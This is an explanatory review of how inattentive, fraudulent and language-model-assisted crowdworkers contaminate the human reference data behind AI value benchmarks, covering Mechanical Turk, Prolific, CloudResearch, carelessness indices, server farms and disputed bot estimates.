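# Inattention, fraud and covert language model use among online crowdworkers

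## Crowdworkers as the source of human value data

Crowdworkers are people who earn money task by task through a website. They label photographs, transcribe recordings and fill in surveys for researchers they never meet. Psychologists have depended on them for well over a decade, and since about 2020 computer scientists have also bought their answers to test whether a language model's moral judgements and opinions resemble those of people. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The comparison makes sense only if the human answers are the crowdworkers' own honest work. Some crowdworkers click through without reading, others lie about who or where they are, and a growing number pass the questions to a language model. When they use a language model, the researcher ends up comparing one model with another.

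### From a question to an agreement score

To build a value benchmark, researchers write a set of items, such as short moral scenarios or opinion poll questions. They pay people to answer, and the pooled answers become the human reference, the standard for scoring the model. They then give the model the same items and measure model–human agreement, which is how closely its answers match the human reference.

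Suppose researchers ask 100 crowdworkers whether it is wrong for a woman to look through her partner's messages without asking him, and 60 choose "wrong", 25 "not wrong" and 15 "it depends". The researchers then put the question to the model 100 times and get 80, 5 and 15. The crudest score compares only the most popular answers, and since both are "wrong", the model gets a perfect score. A finer score compares the two distributions. The gaps are 20, 20 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum is 20, so agreement is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. (The sum is halved because every point one option gains is lost by another, so each difference is counted twice.) Only the finer score reflects that a quarter of the crowdworkers chose "not wrong", an answer the model rarely gave.

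When people rate acts on a scale, researchers often average the ratings for each scenario and correlate these averages with the model's ratings across all scenarios. A high correlation doesn't show that the model's ratings match people's, because a model that rated every act exactly one point more harshly than people do would still correlate perfectly with them.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 people either did not read the item or pasted it into a chatbot. The contamination rate, the share of answers in the human reference that are not a person's own considered answers, is then 20 percent. The 0.80 measures agreement with a mixture of considered answers and these 20 others, and may be too high or too low depending on what those 20 answers are.

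### Datasets that crowdworkers built

Two of the best-known value datasets date from 2020 and were built using workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Workers wrote short everyday scenarios and other workers labelled them, for instance as acceptable or clearly wrong. A model's score is the share of labels it reproduces. Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101 by showing workers brief situations, many from advice columns and internet forums, and asking them to write a "rule of thumb" in a sentence of their own. Workers then sorted the rules into fixed categories, for instance by how many people would probably agree with them. Both datasets contain free text and bounded responses, which are answers chosen from fixed options or a scale.

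Kirk and colleagues recruited participants for PRISM (2024) through Prolific, a British platform that specialises in research participants. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models, rated the replies on a numerical scale, and described in their own words what they wanted from such a system. Dillion and colleagues used only ratings in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). They compared the moral judgements of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with average human ratings of 464 scenarios and reported a correlation of 0.95. They took the human ratings from several earlier psychology studies, so the data behind this much-quoted figure do not come from a single platform or year.

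Some value benchmarks avoid crowdworkers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) uses human answers from a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by random sampling. Crowdwork platforms are opt-in panels, meaning that people sign themselves up. This self-selection makes them unrepresentative even if everyone answers honestly, and it also lets in anyone who wants the money.

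### How the platforms recruit, pay and approve

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026. A researcher, or "requester", posted a survey and chose how much to pay each worker. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, Amazon added a fee of 20 percent, plus another 20 percent if the task called for ten or more workers, as nearly all surveys did. Workers applied with a name, an email address and a country of residence. They also had to supply tax details and pass an automated identity check, which typically took a few minutes, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* from before the closure.

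Requesters had 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, after which Amazon approved it automatically. They could refuse to pay for an answer they believed to be wrong. That rule suits transcription, but requesters have no answer key for moral opinions, and careless ones that nobody examined were approved. Amazon's statistical models also used approvals to help award "Masters" status, which gave workers access to more restricted tasks. A long record of approvals could therefore reflect careful work or inattentive requesters.

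Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the marketplace two months later. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no explanation from the company beyond a reference to an "assessment", though Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, described years of decline as workers left for rival sites. Amazon's documentation still claimed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure did not come from a recent count. Value researchers can no longer return to this pool to repeat the questions behind ETHICS or Social Chemistry 101. Requesters can view their own transaction history only until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026).

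Prolific remains open and screens applicants much more strictly. Applicants join a waiting list, and Prolific invites them according to demand for their demographic group. According to Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide*, they must then provide photo identification, a mobile number from their country of residence, and a PayPal account in exactly the same name. Each person may hold only one account. Prolific puts an account on hold if its owner uses a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a computer's location, and permanently bans people whose documents contradict what they said about themselves.

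Researchers on Prolific must offer at least £6 or $8 an hour, and the site recommends £9 or $12. These rates are based on the researcher's estimate of how long the study will take. Everyone receives the same fixed reward, so a person who finishes in half the estimated time earns double the hourly rate. If the researcher has not reviewed the work after 21 days, Prolific automatically approves it and pays the participant.

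Refusing payment is harder on Prolific than it was on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows it for failed attention checks (questions that test whether the respondent is reading), but in a study of five minutes or more the participant must fail several. Researchers can also refuse payment for a clear lack of effort, such as typing gibberish when asked for a paragraph. They can refuse it for speed only if a participant finishes more than three standard deviations faster than the average, which is sometimes impossible. If a survey takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four, for example, the cutoff is minus two minutes. Researchers may still drop suspect answers from their analysis if they pay for them. These rules protect honest participants from arbitrary refusals, but they also make approval weak evidence that someone thought about the questions.

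Connect, launched by the American company CloudResearch in July 2022, works similarly. CloudResearch finds participants through online advertising and word of mouth, tests them for honesty and attention when they sign up, and blocks repeat submissions from the same internet address. Pay averages $10 an hour, with a recommended minimum of $7.50, and researchers approve or reject each submission themselves. CloudResearch's *Connect for Researchers* now advertises screening on every study as well as at sign-up, including detection of AI-written content. The company's older MTurk Toolkit recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and lost its supply when Mechanical Turk closed. CloudResearch put the overlap between Connect's participants and Mechanical Turk's at under 15 percent, so Connect drew mostly on different people.

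Survey marketplaces add intermediaries between the researcher and the respondent. The largest, Cint Exchange, connects survey buyers with outside panels. Cint's *ESOMAR 36*, the company's answers to a standard industry questionnaire, reports more than 800 suppliers and 4,600 panels. The suppliers recruit respondents by email, text message, or a wall of paid offers inside an app. They also set the incentive, which may be cash, a gift card, loyalty points or a donation to charity. Someone answering a question about euthanasia may have come from a mobile game to earn a reward. Cint checks respondents on entry for country, duplicate participation, known fraudulent addresses and implausible speed. It does not host the questionnaire, and it leaves buyers to add checks on the answers.

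### Who is answering, and why

Careless responding, which survey methodologists also call insufficient-effort responding, is the oldest of the problems. The respondent is a real person with a true identity who answers without reading or thinking enough to give an informative answer. They may hold firm views on the subject that their answers do not reflect. Estimates of how common careless responding is differ greatly depending on how it is counted.

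Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and take surveys for the reward, often under a false identity. They commonly lie about their location, because many studies admit only Americans. Rented remote servers, which the literature calls server farms, can make a computer abroad appear to be in the United States, and they also help one person run several accounts. A false location damages value data even if the respondent answers the moral questions sincerely, because the researcher records the answers under the wrong country.

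A scripted bot is a simple program that fills in a survey in place of a person, using fixed rules rather than a language model. It can tick boxes but can rarely write a relevant answer to an open-ended question. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, regard these older bots as less sophisticated and easier to catch than what followed.

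Language models came next, and they enter the data in two ways. An AI-assisted answer is one that a human respondent submits after a model has supplied all or a material part of it. An AI agent is a language model system that, once somebody has started it, completes the survey by itself, reading and clicking through the pages in a web browser. In practice, language model use overlaps with fraud and inattention, since a bogus respondent may run an agent, and a bored but genuine participant may paste a tedious question into a chatbot for the same reason that another clicks at random.

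Tools that detect language model assistance do not detect automated agents, and vice versa. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes two separate checks, one for people who copy text from tools such as ChatGPT into free-text boxes, and one for mouse movements, pacing and similar signs of an automated browser. Neither check covers a participant who asks a chatbot which option to tick and then ticks it by hand. This gap matters for value benchmarks because much of their data consists of ticked options.

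### Three routes of model influence

Rilla and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, classify the effects of language models by how they arise. They call the first type partial mediation, in which a participant uses a model for some aspect of the task, such as translating the instructions, improving the wording, finding ideas or working out how to earn the most. In one of their pilot studies on Prolific, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, which suggests but does not prove that they used a model in this way.

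The harm from partial mediation depends on what the participant hands over to the model. A Polish speaker who has a model put her opinion into English has still formed the opinion herself, unlike someone who asks the model what to think of the scenario. Lin (2026) makes this distinction in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, separating help that changes only the wording of a response from help that shapes the process behind it. Rilla and colleagues are warier even of light help, because model output varies less than human writing and leans towards Western, educated and affluent norms. A sample drawn from many countries can therefore lose some of its real variety when participants use a model to translate their answers.

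In full delegation, a worker has an AI agent complete the whole study. Rilla and colleagues name OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the open-source Browser-Use among the tools that can get through a consent form and answer both scales and essay questions. Some agents return control to the worker when they reach a test designed to stop bots, then resume. The worker can also assign the agent a persona, so that the answers seem to come from someone such as a retired farmer with strong opinions. One person can use agents to complete more studies at once than a careless human could. Rilla and colleagues see a continuum from a single AI-written sentence to a wholly automated survey, with no clear cut-off, so any count of "AI use" depends on where the researcher draws the line.

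The remaining route that Rilla and colleagues describe is spillover, in which people change their behaviour because models exist, even when no model is used in the study. In the anticipatory form, a participant in a trust game suspects that the partner is a machine and becomes less cooperative. Residual spillover is a habit carried over from earlier use, such as a turn of phrase picked up from a chatbot or a narrower range of ideas. Normative spillover is a change in what people regard as acceptable, so that using a model in a survey no longer feels like cheating once everyone seems to use one. For the residual form, Rilla and colleagues cite studies of changed language and reduced idea diversity, mostly from settings other than paid surveys. They present the normative form as plausible but not demonstrated.

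A contamination rate also does not capture spillover well. A player who suspects that the others are machines still gives their own answer, so it does not count as contaminated, but it differs from the answer they would have given ten years earlier. Countermeasures can make spillover worse, since a stern warning about AI at the start of a study reminds everyone that the other participants may be machines.

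Lin keeps the three routes and adds a ranking of research settings by risk. Tasks that involve a lot of writing are the most exposed, with reported model use approaching one third in text-rich crowdwork. Browser-based cognitive experiments are an emerging weak point, and supervised or identity-vetted studies carry less risk. The well-known value datasets do not fit this ranking neatly. ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 required plenty of writing, but their workers did it before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so carelessness and false identity are the likelier faults there. PRISM came later and fits two of Lin's settings, because it is rich in text and drew on a vetted pool. That vetting does not remove the risk of model use, since a passport check can confirm who owns an account but not who wrote the text.

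Lin also asks when researchers should stop treating AI help as contamination and accept it as part of how people now respond. Lin's answer is that researchers must specify whose thinking each study is meant to measure. A sociologist might reasonably want to study what people conclude with a chatbot's help, but a value benchmark needs human reference data that is independent of the models being evaluated.

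## Careless answering and how common it is

Some careless respondents click more or less at random. Others choose the same option throughout, which survey researchers call straightlining, or alternate between the two ends of the scale. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* calls "random responding" a misleading name for the whole problem, because humans cannot produce truly random sequences and careless answers often follow a pattern, such as 1-2-3-4-5 repeated down the page.

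Another habit is to agree with everything. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a Pew Research Center study by Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), asked Americans seven approval questions about subjects that appeal to opposite political camps, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Angela Merkel and the 2010 health care law. On a crowdwork platform, 4 percent of respondents gave a favourable answer to all seven. To check whether these people were just ticking the first option, the researchers ran a follow-up with the options in random order, and the habit persisted. Some respondents seem to have mistaken the poll for market research, since they typed "Great product" in reply to unrelated questions. In a moral survey, someone with this habit would presumably call almost any act acceptable.

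Skimming is harder to see in the data. Suppose a scenario describes a man who takes his neighbour's bicycle after asking her permission. A worker who stops reading at "bicycle" condemns him, and the answer looks like a sincere moral judgement. Brief lapses in attention have the same effect on a single item. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik stresses that even people who are trying hard have such lapses, and that this does not make the rest of their data poor. Boredom also builds up when people answer the same kind of questionnaire repeatedly. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small interview study of people who had done so for many months. They coped with it by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral.

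### Careless respondents and careless answers

Published estimates usually give the share of people who are careless, whereas the contamination rate of a human reference is the share of answers that are careless, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose 100 people each answer 50 items, giving 5,000 answers. Ten of them stop reading halfway through and give 250 careless answers. The other 90 each lose concentration on two items, which adds 180. A survey methodologist would report that 10 percent of respondents were careless, but 8.6 percent of the answers were. Dropping those ten respondents would also remove 250 good answers, and 4 percent of the remaining answers would still be careless.

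Kennedy and colleagues found real respondents of this mixed kind. Their survey included six open-ended questions, and 201 respondents copied text from websites for at least one of them. Only seven did so for all six, and the average was two. The question that prompted the most copying asked what people would like elected leaders in Washington to get done. Two thirds of the copied answers to it came from online biographies of George Washington, apparently because respondents had pasted the question into a search engine and copied what came up. These respondents' other answers were often poor too, and many named a state when asked for a city. One bad answer is therefore some reason to distrust a person's other answers, but researchers cannot assume that all of them are worthless.

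### Indices computed after the survey

Researchers can plant questions in a survey to catch inattention, or look for signs of it afterwards in the ordinary answers. In the second approach, they compute an index for each person, choose a cutoff, and exclude everyone beyond it.

The simplest index is the longest run of identical answers. If a respondent answers a ten-item scale with 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, the longest run is the six 4s from the second item to the seventh. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) repeats a common rule of thumb that a run longer than half the scale indicates carelessness, so this respondent fails. Someone who alternates between 1 and 5 has a longest run of one and passes, as do most people who click at random. The rule can also flag attentive people, who will rate all ten items the same if every item describes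 flagrant cruelty. Questionnaire designers reduce this risk by wording some items in the opposite direction, so that a consistent opinion requires different answers.

Variability within a person is the standard deviation of that person's answers. It is about 0.8 for the string above, zero for ten identical answers, and about 2.1 for the 1-5 zigzag. A very low value points to straightlining, even if the person occasionally gave a different answer. It does little to detect random clicking, which gives a standard deviation of around 1.4 on a five-point scale, because an attentive person whose opinions differ from item to item can easily have the same value.

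Using response time to detect careless answering requires a judgement about how fast anyone can read. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, set their limit at three minutes. Their survey had 106 items and a video of about 75 seconds, so allowing one second per item plus the video gave 181 seconds. A research assistant who went through the survey as fast as possible while still reading each question got the same result. Other researchers set the limit at half or a third of the median time. Total time cannot identify a person who rushes through the questions but leaves the page open afterwards. In Douglas and colleagues' data, Mechanical Turk workers took at least as long on average as Prolific participants, yet 17 percent of them finished within three minutes, compared with 10 percent on Prolific.

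Consistency indices compare answers to similar items. For the synonym index, researchers find pairs of items that people tend to answer alike, such as those correlating above 0.60 across the whole sample. For each person, they then correlate the answers to the first item of every pair with the answers to the second. The correlation is clearly positive for an attentive person and near zero for someone clicking at random. For the even–odd index, researchers split each subscale into its even-numbered and odd-numbered items, average each half, and check whether the two halves agree across subscales. Both methods need a long questionnaire with several items on each topic. A value survey with one scenario about euthanasia and another about tax evasion may contain no usable pairs. A correlation also cannot be calculated for straightliners, because their answers never vary.

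Asking the same question twice is a cruder way to test consistency. Douglas and colleagues asked whether the government should invest in green energy, then asked again 21 questions later. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.87 on Prolific but only 0.54 on Mechanical Turk. Few people change their minds about energy policy within ten minutes, so much of the gap probably comes from carelessness.

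Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a person's combination of answers is, given how the items go together in the sample. If x is the list of the person's answers, μ the list of sample averages, and S the covariance matrix, which records how much the items vary separately and together, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two items, about lying to a friend and lying to a colleague, correlate at 0.8. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of about 1.1. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a D² of 10, although neither answer is unusual on its own. The index is poor at detecting people who tick the midpoint throughout, since they usually sit close to the average. It also gives high values to sincere people with unusual moral views, so a strict cutoff in value research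 could remove minority opinions that belong in the human reference.

These indices mostly pick out different people. *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* (2025) applied four of them to 3,428 people who had completed a questionnaire, and excluded anyone more than two standard deviations from the mean in the suspicious direction. The longest run excluded 55 people, low variability 128, the synonym index 83, and the even–odd index 414. These counts add up to 680, but only 602 people (17.6 percent) failed at least one index, so at most 78 failed two or more. The longest run alone would have put carelessness at 1.6 percent.

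If an index follows a bell curve, a cutoff two standard deviations from the mean on one side also excludes about 2.3 percent of people, however carefully everyone answered. The same study flagged nearly as many people as careless in the laboratory (16 percent) as online (18 percent). Laboratory participants may be almost as careless as online ones, or the indices may have flagged many people who were paying attention.

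### Estimates of careless responding

Several estimates fall near one respondent in ten. In an influential 2012 study, Meade and Craig combined several indices and classed about 10 to 12 percent of undergraduates as careless on a long survey taken for course credit. The 2026 study *More than just noise* used a single item with the instruction to select "Neutral", and 126 of 1,112 university students (11.3 percent) chose something else. Neither sample consisted of crowdworkers.

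Jones and colleagues pooled earlier studies of alcohol use among crowdworkers. They found 96 eligible studies, of which only 51 had checked for careless answering. Among the 48 that reported a count, the pooled rate of careless answering was 11.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7.6 to 16.5). The rate fell to 8.9 percent when the researchers removed three outlying studies, and rose to 18.6 percent when they corrected statistically for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature.

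Although estimates agree on roughly a tenth, the pooled average of 11.7 percent is a poor guide to what any particular survey will contain, because the studies behind it differ widely. By the usual measure, 99.7 percent of the variation between them is beyond what chance in sampling respondents would produce. Jones and colleagues list a Canadian study on Prolific by Wardell and colleagues that removed 2 of 402 people, and an American study on Mechanical Turk by Weiss and colleagues in which 899 of 1,647 failed.

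Pew's figures are often quoted alongside these but use a different measure. Kennedy and colleagues collected 62,639 interviews from six sources in March and April 2019. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several open-ended answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. By that standard, 7 percent of respondents on the crowdwork platform were bogus, compared with 4 to 6 percent on three opt-in panels and 1 percent on two panels recruited by random sampling of home addresses.

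This definition includes people who live abroad and answer thoughtfully, and it excludes Americans who click at random but type a few sensible sentences, so the figure of 4 to 7 percent cannot serve as an upper or a lower limit on careless responding. Most bogus respondents also passed the usual tests, with 84 percent passing an attention check and 87 percent passing a speed check. The study, which had at least 10,000 interviews from each source, does establish that the way people enter a survey matters. Bogus respondents were far rarer in address-recruited panels, which people cannot join on their own initiative.

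Bogus respondents were also unevenly spread across demographic groups. About 30 percent of them said they were Hispanic, compared with 10 percent of all respondents. One likely reason is that the survey asked about Hispanic identity in a separate yes-or-no question, and someone clicking at random would answer yes half the time. The published percentages imply that roughly 12 percent of respondents who said they were Hispanic were bogus, three times the rate in the whole study. A researcher comparing values across demographic groups could therefore have an acceptable share of bogus respondents overall but a much higher share in a small group.

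### Comparisons between platforms

Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, compared Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific and two commercial panels. They asked behavioural researchers what they most wanted from participants, and settled on attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. They then tested about 4,000 people in two studies, one with filters on who could take part and one without. With filters, CloudResearch and Prolific supplied good data, but Mechanical Turk still did not. A worker's approval rating did not predict the quality of their work.

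Three of the five authors worked for Prolific. The first version of the paper described the use of other platforms as a possible misuse of research budgets, and *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) sharply challenged that claim. According to Douglas and colleagues, the CloudResearch team objected that many of its quality filters had been switched off, and the Prolific group then added the second study with the filters on. A technical error had distorted some of that study's dishonesty figures for women, which Peer and colleagues later corrected without changing their conclusions.

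Douglas and colleagues, who had no connection with any of the platforms, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources: Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, and a pool of psychology students. The CloudResearch participants came through its MTurk Toolkit, so they were vetted Mechanical Turk workers. The table gives the pass rates for some of the criteria and the percentage of people who counted as "high-quality" respondents, meaning they failed no more than one of five attention checks and met every other criterion.

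| Criterion (% meeting it) | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "strongly agree" when told to | 94 | 97 | 98 | 93 | 89 |
| Recalled a colour named in the consent form | 76 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 93 |
| Took more than three minutes | 83 | 89 | 90 | 79 | 82 |
| Left a sensible comment or none | 82 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Had a location no other participant shared | 53 | 90 | 90 | 89 | not used |
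| Said their own data were good | 54 | 80 | 86 | 85 | 77 |
| High-quality respondent | 26 | 62 | 68 | 53 | 53 |

The evidence does not show that 32 percent of Prolific participants were careless. Two honest people in the same town can share a location, and the final question invited people to admit that they had been distracted or had answered without reading, with no effect on their pay. Fourteen percent of Prolific participants did so, far more than failed any single attention check, but they may have been unusually frank about ordinary lapses. The ranking of the platforms is more trustworthy than the absolute figures because everyone took the same survey. Mechanical Turk came last in quality by a wide margin. Despite its low fees, each high-quality respondent there cost $4.36, compared with $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch and $8.17 on Qualtrics.

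### Why the figures range so widely

Published estimates of the share of online respondents who answer carelessly range from 3 to almost 50 percent, according to *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024). Some of this spread reflects real differences between groups. Douglas and colleagues found more than twice as many high-quality respondents among Mechanical Turk workers vetted by CloudResearch as among workers who were not recruited through CloudResearch. Both groups had completed at least 100 tasks with an approval rating of 95 percent or more, so approval ratings cannot explain the difference.

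Other evidence suggests that approval ratings do little to screen out carelessness. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, researchers admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed 95 percent of 500 previous tasks successfully, yet 25 percent of the 6,832 respondents claimed to have an illness the researchers had invented. Some may have been lying to qualify for further studies, and others may not have read the list. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in carelessness between Mechanical Turk studies that reported filtering workers by their record and studies that did not mention it. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) suggest that approval ratings miss careless workers because academic researchers generally have to pay everyone who finishes,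 and so rarely reject careless work.

Answer quality on a platform also changes over time, so an estimate from 2019 is weak evidence about the same platform several years later. Cohen and colleagues cite reports that low-quality answers became noticeably more common on Mechanical Turk from mid-2018, and that attentiveness fell there and on Lucid, a survey marketplace, after the pandemic began. Jones and colleagues found no trend by year in the alcohol studies, though they had the year of data collection for only 28 articles.

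The evidence on survey length is mixed. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Bowling and colleagues in which longer surveys produced more carelessness and people grew more careless as a survey went on. Jones and colleagues found no effect of length in their own analysis, but only 16 studies reported length, and the longest survey took 32 minutes. The position of an attention check probably matters too, since a check on the first page cannot detect someone who stops paying attention on the tenth.

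Some studies screen out careless people without counting them, so their very clean samples don't show how common carelessness was among everyone who started. Cohen and colleagues opened their survey with three easy tests, such as picking out a picture of a cat, and recorded no data from those who failed.

Much of the remaining variation comes from the rule for combining checks. Jones and colleagues found that studies with more check items identified more careless people, as one would expect if each item is another chance to slip. Wardell and colleagues excluded 2 of 402 respondents, removing only those who failed at least two of four attention checks and also finished in under 20 minutes. Excluding anyone who failed even one check could have produced a much higher figure from the same respondents.

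The results from Douglas and colleagues let us estimate how much the failures overlap. If the kinds of failure were independent, multiplying the separate pass rates would give the share of people who met the full standard. For Prolific, this gives 68 percent, the same as the observed share. Hurrying, sharing a location and admitting to distraction mostly occurred in different people, so each extra criterion removes a new group. For Mechanical Turk, the calculation gives about 18 percent, well below the observed 26 percent. Failures there tended to occur in the same people, as they would if the marketplace had a core of respondents who did badly on every criterion.

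## Fraud, server farms and suspected bots on Mechanical Turk

Poor-quality responses on Mechanical Turk came to wide attention in August 2018, when a researcher posted on social media that something was wrong with his data and asked whether others had the same problem, and many did. Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, recalls random answers to multiple-choice questions, gibberish in the text boxes, and no sign of correlations that should have been obvious. One researcher's participants expressed warmth towards Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan. Many answers also seemed to come from the same few unlikely places, including a lake in Kansas and a statue in Buffalo.

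Within weeks, *Wired* and *New Scientist* had reported that bots were to blame for the bad answers, though the evidence was thin. CloudResearch's *Concerns About Bots on Mechanical Turk*, an early notice to customers, left open whether they came from bots or from foreign workers disguising their location.

### From repeated locations to rented servers

Survey software such as Qualtrics estimates each respondent's location from their IP address. The estimate is imprecise and can give dozens of addresses across a wide area the same coordinates, so repeated coordinates were a clue to fraud but not proof of it.

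Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, found that workers in two of their own samples were using virtual private servers, which are computers rented in a data centre. A worker in Caracas, for example, can connect from home to a server in the United States and open the survey in its browser, so the survey software records only the server's American address. Other customers of the same data centre appear at the same coordinates.

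Dennis and colleagues argued that blocking these servers would not end the problem, because IP addresses were never meant to identify individuals and workers could move to servers not yet listed. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) called these workers "survey farmers" and linked them to the collapse of Venezuela's economy, which made even small payments in dollars attractive.

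CloudResearch then tested the bot theory directly. In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman traced about 60 of the suspicious locations to server farms and found 560 workers who had submitted more than 80 percent of their tasks from those locations. They invited these "farmers" to a 20-minute study that paid $2, and more than 140 took part within a day. A comparison group of 100 ordinary workers completed the same study.

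The study checked for bots with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It also included a "honeypot", an extra answer box that people could not see but a form-filling program would complete. Every farmer passed both checks. But most of them failed a four-question English vocabulary test that 96 percent of the comparison group passed. When asked to name a vegetable in a photograph, 89 percent of the farmers wrote "brinjal", the usual word in India, while 95 percent of the comparison group wrote "eggplant".

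The farmers also answered two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can save five people by flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards someone else. In the other, saving the five means pushing a bystander in front of the trolley. The comparison group gave the usual answers, accepting the switch and rejecting the push, but the farmers accepted both. A value benchmark built on the farmers' answers would show people as indifferent to a distinction that most people draw sharply. The farmers may just have had a habit of answering "yes" to everything, which would produce the same result even if their moral views were not unusual.

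### How many respondents hid their location

Moss and Litman picked the heaviest users of server farms, so they could not estimate how common such workers were. Two teams of political scientists did so by checking the internet addresses of everyone who took their surveys. The first team used a commercial service that identifies the country of an address and whether it belongs to a data centre. The second counted addresses that were foreign, missing, shared by several respondents, or on a blacklist of addresses associated with abuse.

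| Survey on Mechanical Turk | Respondents | Flagged by address (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First team, August 2018 | 576 | 17 |
| First team, September 2018 | 1,440 | 26 |
| Second team, August 2018 | 2,000 | about 20 |
| Second team, June 2020 | 1,503 | 12 |
| Second team, July 2020 | 409 | 10 |

The two methods flag somewhat different respondents. When the first team ran its September data through the second team's blacklist, the list flagged some ordinary home connections and missed some rented servers. Both teams still found that the problem predated the scare. The first team checked surveys its members had run since 2013 and flagged more than 15 percent of respondents as early as April 2015. The second team flagged about 18 percent of respondents in two Mechanical Turk datasets from 2015, compared with 4 percent in a commercial panel that year.

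A flagged address does not prove that the answers are bad. In the first team's August survey, 76 percent of server users passed all five quality checks, such as whether their age matched their year of birth, compared with 97 percent of unflagged respondents. In September, just over half of server users did.

Respondents could pass those checks and still be unsuitable for a study of Americans. In August, party allegiance and political ideology correlated at 0.86 among unflagged respondents, as expected in the United States, but at 0.45 among server users. Server users also spent more than four times as long on a short quiz about American politics, probably because they were looking up the answers. People who look up answers can pass a knowledge test and still give political opinions that don't reflect what Americans think.

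Between 2018 and 2020, the second team found that suspicious addresses became less common and implausible answers more common. The researchers asked about rare traits, such as having an artificial limb or belonging to a gang, and flagged anyone who claimed at least two. The share of respondents flagged rose from 6 percent to 21 percent. The team attributed much of the rise to "trolling", meaning deliberately silly or provocative answers, and 14 percent of respondents admitted to answering that way.

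People do lie about such things for fun. Moss, Litman and Robinson, in *Data Quality*, cite a large study of American adolescents in which 253 participants claimed to have artificial limbs, but researchers who visited them at home found only two who did.

Foreign workers who hid their location better could also account for some of the 2020 rise. The second team asked respondents to type the day's date, and 17 percent of the July sample put the day before the month, which Americans rarely do. Some may have been immigrants who had kept the habit. But only 10 percent of the sample had a suspicious IP address, so some people abroad were probably using addresses that looked normal.

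The decline in suspicious addresses did not lead to a lasting recovery in data quality. Another group of researchers ran the same survey among American workers on Mechanical Turk in 2013, 2018, 2019 and 2022, and applied the same cleaning rules each time. They discarded a little over 2 percent of the data in 2013 and almost 90 percent in 2022. After reading the written answers, they attributed the drop in usable data mainly to workers with limited English, many of whom seemed to be trying to answer properly.

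### The claim that 97 percent were not human

Webb and Tangney revived the bot theory in *Too Good to Be True* (2022). They posted a mental health questionnaire on Mechanical Turk and concluded that only 14 of the 529 responses (2.6 percent) came from valid human participants. Many readers took this figure to apply to the whole marketplace.

In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) first objected to Webb and Tangney's use of all 529 people as the denominator. Of these, 193 did not meet the entry requirements, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form, and 44 gave up partway through. Cuskley and Sulik argue that most of these 373 people, who never completed the study, should not count as participants. Among the remaining 156, Webb and Tangney's 14 valid respondents make up 9 percent, which is still very low but more than three times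 the published figure.

Their second objection was that people fail these checks too. About 40 percent of those who took the consent quiz failed it, but between 25 and 45 percent of participants in face-to-face studies also fail to understand parts of a consent form. About 10 percent of the remaining 156 failed the attention checks, but so do 14 to 18 percent of motivated or supervised participants in laboratory studies, whom Webb and Tangney's standard would also classify as bots.

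After the consent quiz, the largest group that Webb and Tangney rejected was 77 people whose answers to two open-ended questions were odd, contradictory or too similar to other people's. The two questions together required at least 20 sentences. Cuskley and Sulik point out that many young adults describing their future will naturally write that they expect to get married or buy a car. They also suggest that some strange answers were "the last gasp of thoroughly bored participants", since the questionnaire took up to 50 minutes and apparently paid about $6.

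Webb and Tangney had also recruited directly from Mechanical Turk, filtering workers by their approval rating on the site but not using an outside service to vet them. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Sulik compared this to drinking from a river fed by a sewer pipe and being surprised by stomach trouble. He expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

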